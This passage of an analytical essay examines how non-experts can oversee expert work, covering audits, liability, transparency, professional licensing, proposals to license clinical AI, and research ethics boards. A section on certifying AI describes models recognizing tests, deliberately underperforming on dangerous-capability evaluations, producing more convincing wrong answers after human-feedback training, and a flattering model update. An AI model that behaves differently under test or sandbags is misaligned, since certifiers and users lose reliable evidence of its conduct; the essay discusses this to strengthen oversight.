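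Their remedy is to plant errors. Suppose a company inserts a mistake into 5% of files and pays $50,000 for each one that the reviewer corrects. A reviewer who catches 80% of them earns an average of $2,000 per check, however rarely the AI system itself makes mistakes. Under the same scheme, the pump manager with $d = 0.02$ would earn an average of only $50 per check. The company needs to know the right answers to the planted cases, and the reviewer must not be able to tell them apart from real ones. The company can create them by altering a correct output or reusing an old mistake that somebody has already corrected, but neither method will produce a kind of error that nobody at the company has ever recognized.

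The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* concludes from earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that a company may rationally prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps reviewers engaged. The company would do better with a system that fails in predictable places, so that reviewers know where to look.

### A sanction on the person who does the work

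An engineer who writes an analysis can do something that the manager who signs it can't: he can take more care. Suppose he could save $2,000 by skipping a step that he knows he ought to do. The company audits a random fraction $a$ of the work, its auditors catch a skipped step with probability $k$, and he then pays a sanction $F$. Cutting the corner stops being worthwhile when

$$a \cdot k \cdot F \ge \$2{,}000.$$

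If the sanction is $100,000 and auditors catch 90% of faults, the company needs to audit about 2.2% of analyses. If the auditors catch only 5%, it needs to audit 40%. If they catch less than 2%, even auditing every analysis is not enough.

This is the best argument that accountability can compensate for missing checks. The manager doesn't need to understand any of the analyses, because a good audit of one in 45 gives the engineer a reason to do them all properly. But without any verification, $k$ is zero and the sanction has no effect.

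Weak auditors are worse than the 40% figure suggests, because they may also fail sound work. The engineer gains from being careful only as much as it lowers his chance of failing an audit. If the auditors fail 5% of faulty analyses and 3% of sound ones, being careful lowers that chance by two percentage points, and the company has to audit everything. If they fail both at the same rate, he gains nothing by being careful.

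Even good audits are limited in how well they can prevent honest mistakes. The threat of an audit can deter the engineer from skipping a step because he knows when he is doing it. If he misunderstands metal fatigue, he may not know that he is making a mistake. Fear of an audit might lead him to study harder or ask a colleague, but only if he suspects that he might be wrong. How much people improve under audit is an empirical question that can't be answered by the arithmetic alone.

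### People who cannot pay

Increasing a financial sanction beyond what a person owns has little further effect on him. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is the most he can lose.

In Shavell's model, a person chooses how much care to take. Care costs him $x$ and lowers the probability $p(x)$ of an accident that would do harm $L$. The best level of care for society minimizes $x + p(x)L$. But if his assets $y$ are smaller than $L$, and he considers only his average gain or loss, he minimizes $x + p(x)y$ instead. He then takes too little care, or none if his assets are low enough. He may also take up a dangerous activity that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm.

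In the checking model, this means replacing $S$ with whatever the signer owns, if that is less. A check is worth $2,000 to a specialist who owns $100,000, so she will no longer hire the engineer who charges $8,000. An engineer who owns $20,000 is also harder to deter from cutting corners. Good auditors would now have to examine 11% of his work. Even if auditors who catch 5% of faults examined all of it, his expected loss would be only $1,000, half of what he saves by cutting corners.

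In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the problem of a person who can't pay from that of a person nobody ever traces. In the checking model, if tracing becomes half as likely, doubling the sanction restores the signer's incentive to check, provided that she can pay it. If she can't pay, a larger sanction adds no incentive.

Insurance could cover the losses that the person with $30,000 can't pay himself. But he may well choose to go without it, because if he buys cover for the whole $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. The law can make him buy it, and Shavell found that compulsory full cover produces the right amount of care if insurers can observe care and charge accordingly. If they can't observe it, a fully insured person has no reason to take care, and the requirement makes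 things worse. An insurer could easily see whether the pump manager had hired an outside engineer, but would find it much harder to see whether he had redone the calculation or skimmed it.

Shavell goes through several other remedies:

- Making an employer or parent company liable works to the extent that it has money and can control what the person does.
- Safety regulation doesn't depend on anyone's wealth, but the regulator has to know what to require.
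- Prison can frighten people who have little to lose financially, though it is costly to impose.
- A minimum level of assets keeps poorer firms out, including, as Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes, some that it would be better to let in.

A richer defendant or the threat of prison makes the sanction real again. It doesn't make the signer any better at spotting errors.

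Shavell also found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, which excuses anyone who took proper care. Care then removes the whole liability instead of only making an accident less likely. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that Shavell's analysis treats care as effort, not as money spent. The negligence rule's drawback is that people will aim for whatever a court accepts as proper care. If a court accepts a completed checklist, a signer who could pay the full $1 million avoids $25,000 in expected sanctions by filling it in, even if the checklist cannot catch any errors.

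### Why an uninformed superior approves

The pump manager is entitled to reject the agent's analysis, but she has no grounds for doing so. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*, and they model how someone can have the first without the second.

A superior and a subordinate have to choose one project from several, or none. At first all the projects look alike, and each of the two would find at least one of them very bad. Both can put effort into learning more. The superior succeeds with probability $E$ and then picks the project she likes best, worth $B$ to her. If she fails, the subordinate may still have succeeded, with probability $e$, and he proposes his own favourite. This is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures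 how far their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

$$E B + (1 - E)\, e\, \alpha B.$$

An uninformed superior approves whatever the informed subordinate proposes. This can be a sensible choice. If $B$ is $100,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.8, his proposal is worth $80,000 to her on average. Refusing it gets her nothing, and if she picks a project herself, she might choose the terrible one. The subordinate therefore has real authority even though she keeps formal authority. He gains more control when she is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it arrives.

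The manager's approval makes sense only because the model assumes two things about the subordinate. He admits when he has learned nothing, since a random proposal might hurt him too, and even his favourite project leaves her no worse off than no project. If the person or system advising her bluffs when it doesn't know, she loses both protections. Threatening the adviser with a sanction he would feel could bring his interests closer to hers, and may work better than threatening her.

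Formal authority can sometimes get a manager evidence she can check. Aghion and Tirole note that if she knows that some project would harm her, and her subordinate can produce evidence that she can verify, she can refuse to approve anything until he rules that project out. The pump manager, for example, could withhold her signature until somebody breaks a test shaft on a rig, because she can read that result without following the mathematics.

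In this model, more supervision makes a subordinate put less effort into finding good projects, because he expects his superior to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole make an exception for cases where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or tax evasion. In those cases, more monitoring makes people behave better. The exception covers an engineer who skips a required step, but not one who is deciding which of several unfamiliar designs to recommend.

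### Watching decisions instead of results

If the manager can't judge an expert's results, she might watch his decisions more closely. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows how this can make the decisions worse.

His worked example can be illustrated with inspectors who must say whether each shaft has a hidden crack, as half of them do. A good inspector always notices a crack, but when the shaft is sound, his judgment is no better than a coin toss. A bad inspector's judgment is no better than that on any shaft. Half of all inspectors are good, but none of them knows which kind he is, and each wants his client to think he is good.

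If the client learns only whether each verdict turned out to be right, an inspector does best by reporting what he sees, and he is right 5/8 of the time. Now let her see the verdicts too, and suppose at first that she expects honest reports. This is the probability she would give to his being good:

| | Shaft was cracked | Shaft was sound |
|---|---|---|
| He said "cracked" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| He said "sound" | 0 | 1/2 |

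An inspector never looks worse for saying "cracked" than for saying "sound", and sometimes looks much better. Inspectors who see nothing wrong will therefore say "cracked" anyway. The client gets the same verdict on every shaft, it is right half the time, and she learns nothing about which inspectors are good.

This happens only under certain conditions. One verdict has to reflect much better on the inspector's ability than the other. If good inspectors wrongly report a crack in no more than a quarter of sound shafts, inspectors still report honestly, and seeing their verdicts helps the client recognize the good ones. It also matters whether the client sees the result. "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure," Prat writes, and the less likely the client is to see the result, the less closely she can watch the decisions without encouraging conformity. This is troubling for AI work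 whose errors surface late or never, because an overseer then has to rely mostly on watching the expert's decisions closely.

As evidence from practice, Prat cites a 1992 comparison in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professional investors watch pension fund managers much more closely. This fits his theory but is only suggestive, because the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

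Two later papers complicate the advice to look at results. *Costly transparency* finds that observing consequences can also hurt the client when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If 5% of shafts are cracked, an inspector who wants to be right as often as possible may pass them all, which makes him right 95% of the time but means he misses every dangerous shaft. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* notes that models like Prat's leave out effort. The older theory of career concerns includes effort, and in it people work harder the more their superior sees. Watching an inspector's decisions could therefore help if he is likely to be lazy but hurt if he is likely to be timid.

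### Explaining expert reasons to laypeople

An overseer may ask for explanations as well as decisions. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that requiring experts to justify their actions to people outside their field can damage their expertise. He says outsiders can't evaluate many of an expert's real reasons, either because assessing them takes training or because they rest on trained perception, as when a paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is seriously ill. The requirement therefore pressures experts to offer reasons that laypeople can follow, and this pressure distorts what experts say and do.

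The philosopher Onora O'Neill had warned that experts would invent reasons to give the public. Nguyen thinks this is the mildest outcome. When overseers can check the stated reasons, experts may take only actions they can defend in public. In the worst case, they adopt the public measure as their own goal. Congress once criticized the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds American artists, because plays it had supported did badly at the box office. The agency could have kept choosing the best plays, but only from those likely to sell, or it could have started choosing plays because they would sell.

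His most troubling example comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting convictions. Reducing poverty also reduces trafficking, but it leads to fewer convictions, so a country that succeeded this way could appear to be failing.

Nguyen accepts that experts can reason as they like and be judged by results when a layperson can recognize success, such as a bridge staying up. In other fields, laypeople choose the wrong measure because they lack the expertise to choose a better one. For years the watchdog Charity Navigator rated charities largely by how little they spent on administration, which pushed some of them to employ too few people to do the job. A shaft is more like a bridge, but the manager may have to wait six years to learn whether it succeeded.

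An institution can also appoint expert regulators who can follow the reasons, but the public then has to decide whether to trust the regulators. Nguyen fully grants that secrecy protects corrupt experts along with skilled ones, and he regards transparency as a trade-off that is often worth making, especially where power is great or where the experts' knowledge doesn't cover the whole decision. Engineers who build software for sentencing criminals, for example, have no special knowledge of fairness. His cases show how a bad measure can distort expert work, but they don't show how much corruption or incompetence the same scrutiny prevented, so they can't settle how much scrutiny an institution should want.

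The most hopeful reply he considers comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. A layperson can't assess a theoretical physicist, but she can see that aeroplanes stay in the air, so she has reason to trust the engineers who build them. The engineers can assess the materials scientists whose work they use, who can assess applied physicists, and so on until the chain reaches the theorist. Nobody has to explain everything to the layperson, but each person in the chain must know enough to judge the next, and the chain must start from something anyone can test.

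## Credentials: testing the expert instead of the work

The pump manager doesn't have to follow Kitcher's chain every time she needs an engineer, because experienced engineers have already examined the candidates and a licensing board publishes the names of those who passed. She can check the list without knowing anything about metal fatigue.

### How a licence works

American doctors go through roughly five steps. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lists them in a table in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*

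1. *Examination*: The candidate earns a degree from an accredited school and passes national exams. The examiners know the right answers, so this is verification, but only of the answers to their questions.
2. *Supervised practice*: She treats real patients while senior doctors watch and rate her.
3. *Registration*: A state board licenses her for a defined scope of practice. Each hospital then decides which procedures she may perform there and reviews her results.
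4. *Discipline*: The board investigates complaints and can fine her or order retraining.
5. *Withdrawal*: The board can suspend or revoke her licence, and a hospital can suspend her privileges. Both protect only future patients.

Other doctors therefore carry out the main tests of a doctor's ability before most of her patients meet her. She can be disciplined or lose her credentials only after somebody has noticed a problem.

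Suppose licensed engineers get 95% of fatigue analyses right and unlicensed ones get 80% right. The manager is less likely to get a wrong analysis if she hires a licensed engineer, but one in twenty of his analyses will still be wrong. His licence can't help her tell which ones, because he holds the same licence for all of them.

### Can a buyer without expertise buy it?

John Wentworth argues in "What Money Cannot Buy" (2020) that a rich buyer may be unable to purchase expertise because he can't distinguish experts from pretenders. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year an English farmer protected his family from the disease by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have paid any price for that knowledge, but he had no way to pick it out from all the useless remedies. Offering more money wouldn't have helped, since it attracts pretenders too.

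The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because an older and riskier method, deliberately infecting people with a mild case of smallpox, was already well known. Doctors used it on the new king within six weeks of the old king's death, and people who knew no medicine could count how many patients survived it.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks when a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another who disagrees. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of bias, and track records. He counts credentials among the appraisals but treats them as a form of agreement, because examiners certify candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept.

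Agreement is worth something only if it depends on the facts. If one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by

$$\frac{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first agrees, claim true})}{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first agrees, claim false})}.$$

A guru's devoted follower is as likely to agree with him when he is wrong as when he is right, so the agreement of even a thousand such followers is no evidence that he is right. Credentials have the same problem when a profession examines candidates on its own mistaken beliefs. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who criticized the mental health professions for having many credentials but little demonstrated skill.

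Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see for themselves. If the same person keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that she has expertise. The novice can then extend some trust to the people that expert trains and certifies.

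This partly answers Wentworth. A buyer without expertise can sometimes use a credential to find someone who has it, but as with Kitcher's chain, the examiners' competence must eventually show in results that a layperson can recognize. In a field where errors never surface, the buyer is back in the king's position, and a licence may be evidence only that members of the profession agree with each other.

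Credentials also don't help when two licensed engineers disagree about the manager's shaft. She would do better to ask how many of each engineer's previous shafts have broken. Goldman admits that novices often can't get this information. A juror, for example, can't collect the track records of rival expert witnesses.

### Exam scores, supervisors' ratings and patient deaths

In medicine, whether credentials predict good work depends on which part of the credential researchers look at. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The study compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients.

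Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days. Since 3.5% of all patients died within a week, the difference in deaths was roughly three per thousand stays. At 30 days, patients of the top-scoring doctors were 3.5% less likely to die, and there was no detectable difference in readmissions.

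The supervisors' ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors had a 2.7% higher death rate than patients of low-rated ones, but the confidence interval ran from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it is surprising that a written exam predicted outcomes better than supervisors who had worked with these doctors for years.

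The supervisors may have been good at judging other things. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* linked their ratings of professionalism and communication to surveys of patients in the doctors' first year of independent work. Doctors with better ratings got better reports from patients on how they behaved and explained things. Supervisors can observe how a trainee talks to patients more easily than they can tell whether a different diagnosis would have saved someone.

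The American Board of Internal Medicine sets the exam and employs several of the researchers. In *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), it announced that "you can draw a straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes. That is too strong for an observational study, because high scorers may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how hard they work. The finding is also about scores, while a patient usually learns only that her doctor is certified.

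A patient's survival also depends on more than the doctor. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* examined in-hospital deaths among patients with five serious conditions. It attributed 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals.

### When a licence saved lives

Early American midwifery laws provide some of the best evidence that licensing itself can help. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers 1900 to 1940, when 22 states began to require licences for midwives. It uses 1,296 yearly observations to compare changes in maternal deaths in states that adopted a law with changes elsewhere.

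Licensing midwives cut maternal deaths by about 7% to 8%. Midwives attended perhaps 40% of births before the First World War, so if the licensing laws didn't change that share, deaths among their patients fell by about 18%. Deaths from tetanus, and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth, didn't fall when the laws came in, so a general improvement in hygiene is less likely to explain the result.

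The licences often required very little. Mississippi set no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor to difficult births. In eight of the 18 states with data from before and after the change, a midwife could qualify with basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even these requirements reduced deaths by about 5%. The estimate was similar for states that set an exam and about 13% for states that required a diploma from a midwifery school, but Anderson and colleagues couldn't rule out that all three kinds of law worked equally well.

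A little instruction could achieve this much because it dealt directly with what was killing women. Infection during or after childbirth caused 38% of maternal deaths in the period. Midwives learned to keep clean, to interfere as little as possible and to recognize when they needed help. Deaths from infection fell by about 8%, and deaths from other causes by about 7%. Enforcement may have mattered too. By many accounts, urban authorities were stricter, and maternal deaths fell by about 9% in towns and cities. In the countryside the fall was less than 4% and not clearly different from zero.

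Doctors had a more impressive credential than midwives, and most states already licensed them by 1900. They blamed midwives for mothers' infections. Yet studies at the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives, so choosing the more highly qualified attendant may have increased a mother's risk. Doctors carried infections from their other patients and often used forceps when they shouldn't have. They may also have seen more of the difficult births, so the comparison is rough.

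### When a credential predicted little

*What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) used six years of data from New York City, which hired more than 50,000 teachers in that time. Only 46% of them had ordinary certification, which traditionally required a year or two of full-time study on an approved course. The researchers compared pupils' test scores in grades four to eight, adjusting for earlier scores, family poverty, classmates and school.

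In mathematics, pupils of certified and uncertified teachers did equally well. The largest significant difference between certified teachers and any other group was 0.02 standard deviations. But the average gap between the top and bottom quarters of elementary school mathematics teachers was 0.33 standard deviations. Every group had good and bad teachers, and certification did little to distinguish them. A teacher's results in the first two years predicted later results more reliably than certification did.

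*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) found a similar result for home repairs. It analysed more than a million requests on a website where tradespeople bid for jobs. The site displayed a badge once it had verified a tradesperson's licence, typically about six days after he uploaded it. That delay let the researchers separate the effect of the badge from the effect of having a licence. Customers were no more likely to hire a tradesperson after his badge appeared, but they were more likely to hire him after his first review.

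States with stricter licensing rules had fewer bidders and higher prices. Customers there didn't give better ratings and weren't more likely to use the site again. Farronato and colleagues confirmed this pattern in the version they published in 2024 and found some evidence that customers treat reviews as a substitute for licences.

However, a customer can give five stars to an electrician whose wiring will start a fire in ten years. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their measures probably miss hidden dangers, harm to other people, and rare but serious mistakes. Customers most need someone else's judgement on these problems, so the study is better evidence against licensing painters than against licensing electricians.

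The four credentials differed in how closely their requirements matched the work. Midwives learned a few practices that prevented common causes of death, and doctors answered questions about diagnosis and treatment. Teachers mostly had to spend time on a course, which may have little to do with getting ten-year-olds to understand fractions.

The researchers also made different comparisons. Anderson and colleagues measured the effect of introducing a licence where there had been none, which can remove the worst practitioners or practices. Farronato and colleagues compared stricter rules with looser ones. Gray and colleagues compared high scores with low scores among people who had all finished medical training. Their result suggests that the exam measured something useful, but it doesn't show how many lives the pass mark saved.

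### What could an AI model's certificate certify?

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) notes that AI systems already do well on questions in the style of medical licensing exams, but the rules on patient care still require a responsible licensed professional. Some health policy researchers now want to license the systems themselves. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) proposed a framework modelled on clinician licensing. In the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a national licensing office for clinical AI, and Bergman explained the details to Penn LDI.

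| Step | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Technical tests of each competency | At least the median human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams |
| Supervised practice | A pilot in accredited centres | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
| Scope | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy | A defined role in one setting, such as taking histories but not prescribing alone |
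| Renewal | Updated tests every year, plus reports on clinical performance | A new licence every one or two years, plus monitoring |

Gray and colleagues found that patients of doctors with higher exam scores die less often, but this finding about people does not show that a model with an even higher score would be safer still. An exam covers a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners infer the rest from how human abilities tend to go together. For example, a person who can solve the hard problems on an exam on material fatigue can almost certainly read the units on a drawing.

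That inference is much less safe with AI models. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which language models could recognize the letters in a word but not reliably count them, which would be rare in a literate adult. Newer models may not make that mistake, but a certifier needs to know where the current gaps are. Suppose an exam has 100 fatigue problems, and two of them concern shafts with a keyway, a slot that holds a gear in place. A model that fails both and solves everything else scores 98%. If all the pump company's shafts have keyways, the model has failed every problem relevant to the company.

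Certifiers can reduce this risk by testing narrower tasks. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) describes two lists they could start from, one of 58 competencies drawn up for physicians and one of 121 medical tasks for evaluating language models, from writing notes to supporting diagnoses. The longer list is probably safer for certifying AI because it assumes less about which abilities go together, though no list will include every difference that matters.

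Uneven ability is also why Konrad and colleagues want institutions to authorize each use separately. According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, the Bressman proposal would give developers a licence for the base model, with a specified scope of practice. Bergman argues that clinical risk arises where a system is deployed, and he wants hospitals to measure results on their own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, as a warning that a vendor's good results may not carry over to another hospital.

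### New versions

A company can replace an AI model overnight, while a surgeon's abilities usually change slowly. Konrad and colleagues mention an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after the model began flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Certifying the previous version would not have revealed this problem, and an annual retest could have come months too late.

Retesting every version is possible if enough cases with known answers exist. If a model gets a fraction $q$ of cases wrong, its chance of getting through $n$ random cases without an error is $(1-q)^n$. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below $q$, a certifier therefore needs a flawless run of about

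$$n \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

cases. That means 300 cases for an error rate of 1%, and 3,000 for one of 0.1%. For the shaft analyses, each case would need a reliable answer, for example from a test rig that had loaded the shaft until it broke. The certifier could reuse the cases for later versions, as long as developers hadn't trained their models on them.

A model can be easier to certify than a person because it can sit a 3,000-problem exam, which no engineer could do, and the result applies to every identical copy running under the same conditions. The pump manager could learn more from a certificate tied to one frozen version and one kind of shaft than from an engineer's licence. But every copy would also have any gap that the test missed.

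### Models that recognize a test

Human candidates know when they are taking an exam, but this does little harm because they can't display knowledge they don't have. Recognizing a test doesn't help a model calculate stresses correctly either, unless it has memorized the answers. Conduct is harder to certify, because a model that detects a test might admit doubt, stay within its scope and hand over cases it can't manage, then behave differently at work.

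Konrad and colleagues report a study in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. The score shows that the model could spot tests when asked, not that it behaved differently during them. But another study they cite found that language models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities if prompted or trained to. Such underperformance would undermine a certificate that a model cannot do something harmful.

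The odds formula shows how much a certifier could lose. Suppose a conduct test is as good as the recalculation in the first shaft example, so that a pass raises the odds that a model is careful at work from 9 to 1 to 45 to 1. If careless models recognize the test three times out of four and then behave carefully, it catches only 20% of them instead of 80%. A pass now raises the odds to about 11 to 1, hardly better than before the test. (These figures are invented too.)

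Supervised practice should help, because real work doesn't look like a test, but that depends on whether the supervisors can recognize bad work. Konrad and colleagues cite evidence that training models on human feedback can make their wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. Supervisors' ratings also performed poorly in Gray and colleagues' study, which is another reason for caution, although reviewing individual AI cases is a different job from rating a trainee's overall competence. A licensing board could check the supervisors' judgment by comparing their verdicts with what later happened to the patients.

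To decide when to withdraw a licence, a licensing body would also need to know how the AI system performs after release, and regulators often don't require anyone to plan for collecting that information. In a review that Konrad and colleagues cite, only 9.0% of documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a study designed to follow performance after release.

A board also needs the power to act on bad results. Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a draft for state legislatures, would create a board of technologists and clinicians to license medical AI. The board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market. The bill presents this requirement as protection against doctors who want to keep out competitors, and the history of the midwives suggests the worry is reasonable.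 But the requirement could also let a minority of the board block a new limit after evidence of harm appears.

Licensing the model does not settle what the human professional's own credential means. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that existing licences don't define what the holder vouches for when an AI system produced the substance of the work. Among other things, it suggests a narrower credential for a specific AI-assisted workflow. For the pump company, an examiner could put known errors into a sample of shaft analyses and count how many the manager and her agent catch together. She would probably fail at first, but she could add an outside engineer or a test rig to the workflow and retake the exam.

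## Research ethics boards and the science they approve

A licensed doctor usually needs separate approval to test an unproven drug on volunteers. In the United States, that approval comes from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people that reviews a study before it begins. Congress made such boards a condition of federal health research grants in 1974, two years after a news report revealed that government researchers at Tuskegee, Alabama, had studied Black men with syphilis for decades without offering them penicillin.

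Research ethics boards are in a similar position to the pump manager. They have to approve expert work in advance, and some of their members have no training in the field.

### What a board receives, decides and records

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes the process in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). A researcher sends the board a protocol (the detailed plan of the study) and related documents, such as the consent form that volunteers will sign. For an early drug trial, these documents usually include an investigator brochure, in which the company summarizes what it knows about the drug from animal experiments and any earlier trials.

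The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it. If the study carries more than minimal risk, a majority of the members, including at least one non-scientist, must meet to discuss it, and the board normally reviews it again every year. The board must follow written procedures and keep minutes. Good minutes show who attended, how they voted, who withdrew because of a conflict of interest, and why the board asked for changes.

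Before approving a study, the board must find that volunteers will give informed consent, that the researchers will choose them fairly and that the volunteers' data will stay confidential. It must also find that the researchers have minimized the risks, and that those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce.

This last requirement calls for a judgment about the science. Let $r$ be the harm that volunteers can expect on average. The drug works with probability $p$, in which case they gain $b$. The trial gives a reliable answer with probability $s$, and that answer is worth $k$ to future patients. The regulations contain no formula, but a board that calls the risk reasonable is in effect judging that

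$$r \le p\,b + s\,k.$$

To estimate $p$, someone has to know how strongly the animal experiments support the drug. The value of $s$ depends on the trial's design. If doctors give the new drug to their healthier patients, nobody will be able to tell whether the drug or the patients' better health explains the result. Then $s$ is close to zero, and unless the volunteers themselves are likely to benefit, even a small risk is unreasonable. The board also needs ethical judgment to weigh harm to some people against benefit to others, but it can't do that well with bad estimates.

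### An invented medical device

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a testimony to Congress, describes an undercover test of the system that GAO ran in 2008 and 2009. The investigators, who had no medical expertise, invented a company whose only location was a mailbox. They also invented an implant that would supposedly help women heal after surgery. The implant matched several of the government's examples of a "significant risk" device.

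They wrote a vague protocol using information from the internet. They forged a CV and a medical licence for a researcher who didn't exist, and falsely claimed that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device for sale. Then they sent everything to three real boards, which were private and independent of any research institution.

The first board asked for minor edits to make the consent form understandable at a fifth-grade reading level, and the investigators rewrote it with the help of medical websites. All seven members then voted to approve the study. In the minutes, they called the device "probably very safe" and decided it needed no risk assessment, because they had accepted the claim about FDA clearance. Nobody had searched FDA's online database, which held no record of any clearance, or asked to see the animal studies that the protocol mentioned.

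The second board did ask for the results of the animal studies. The third wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions, and asked when and where the testing would take place. The investigators couldn't answer without medical knowledge and a great deal of work, so they withdrew. In a later interview, a member of the third board called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously to reject it.

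The investigators also invented a board. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) registered it through an online form and listed it in a public directory. The investigators advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!", and a real company asked it to approve a new clinic for trials involving invasive surgery. Five other companies enquired.

HHS then approved an assurance for the fake device company. An assurance is a formal promise to follow the research rules, and this one named the fake board as the reviewer. The law required HHS to consider whether the board was adequate, but HHS officials said they didn't check whether the information in assurances was true. Three employees handled about 600 assurances a month.

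None of the three real boards questioned the forged CV or licence, and one of the two that rejected the device said the assurance number had made the company look credible. Complete paperwork was poor evidence because a fake company could supply it almost as easily as a real one. Substantive questions worked better because a company that had tested its device could have answered them from its files. Fabricating the answers was too much work for the investigators in 2009, but today's AI models would make it much easier, so a board might now need the raw data or confirmation from the laboratory.

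Some of the missing checks required no expertise. A clerk could have looked up the FDA clearance or called the state licensing board. The pump manager could likewise confirm that her agent had used the current drawing and a grade of steel the forge sells. But it takes some knowledge of surgery to think of asking for an incision diagram.

The investigators picked boards that required little initial paperwork, so the test doesn't show that a third of all boards would approve a fake device. But a dishonest company might choose its board the same way. After the test, the first board agreed to stop taking on new FDA-regulated studies and later closed. HHS added a notice to its website saying that a board's registration doesn't mean HHS has evaluated its competence.

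### What the brochures leave out

Even a conscientious board can judge the science only from what it receives. *Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures* (Wieschowski, Chin and colleagues, 2018) examined 109 brochures for early drug trials that three German boards had approved, mostly between 2010 and 2016. The brochures described 708 animal experiments testing whether a drug worked.

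An experimenter can get a misleading result by giving a drug to the healthier mice, or by measuring tumours more generously when she knows which mice received it. Researchers prevent the first problem by assigning animals at random (randomization) and the second by hiding which animals received the drug (blinding). They should also calculate beforehand how many animals they need, because small groups can differ by chance.

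The brochures described randomization in only 4% of the experiments, and never described blinding or a sample size calculation. They cited published reports for 80 of the experiments, so Wieschowski and colleagues could compare the two descriptions of each.

| Information given | All 708 experiments, in the brochure | 80 published experiments, in the brochure | The same 80, in the journal |
|---|---|---|---|
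| Number of animals | 26% | 10% | 91% |
| Control group | 46% | 38% | 98% |
| Randomization | 4% | 1% | 28% |
| Blinded measurement of results | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Calculation of sample size | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A board member could therefore have found some of the missing information in a library. But for 89% of the experiments, the brochure cited no publication. Researchers may have randomized many of those experiments without the brochure mentioning it, and the board couldn't tell which ones.

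Only 6% of the experiments found that the drug had no effect. Companies may have left out failures or designed experiments that tended to produce successes. They may have developed only drugs that succeeded every time, though Wieschowski and colleagues think this unlikely. If each experiment has a 5% chance of a false success, a useless drug has about a 64% chance of appearing to work at least once in 20 experiments. If the company reports only the successes, the drug will look promising to the board.

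The three boards weren't a random sample, and most of the brochures also mentioned some evidence from humans. But the same documents go to the German drug regulator, so it apparently found such brochures acceptable too.

### Instructions and expertise

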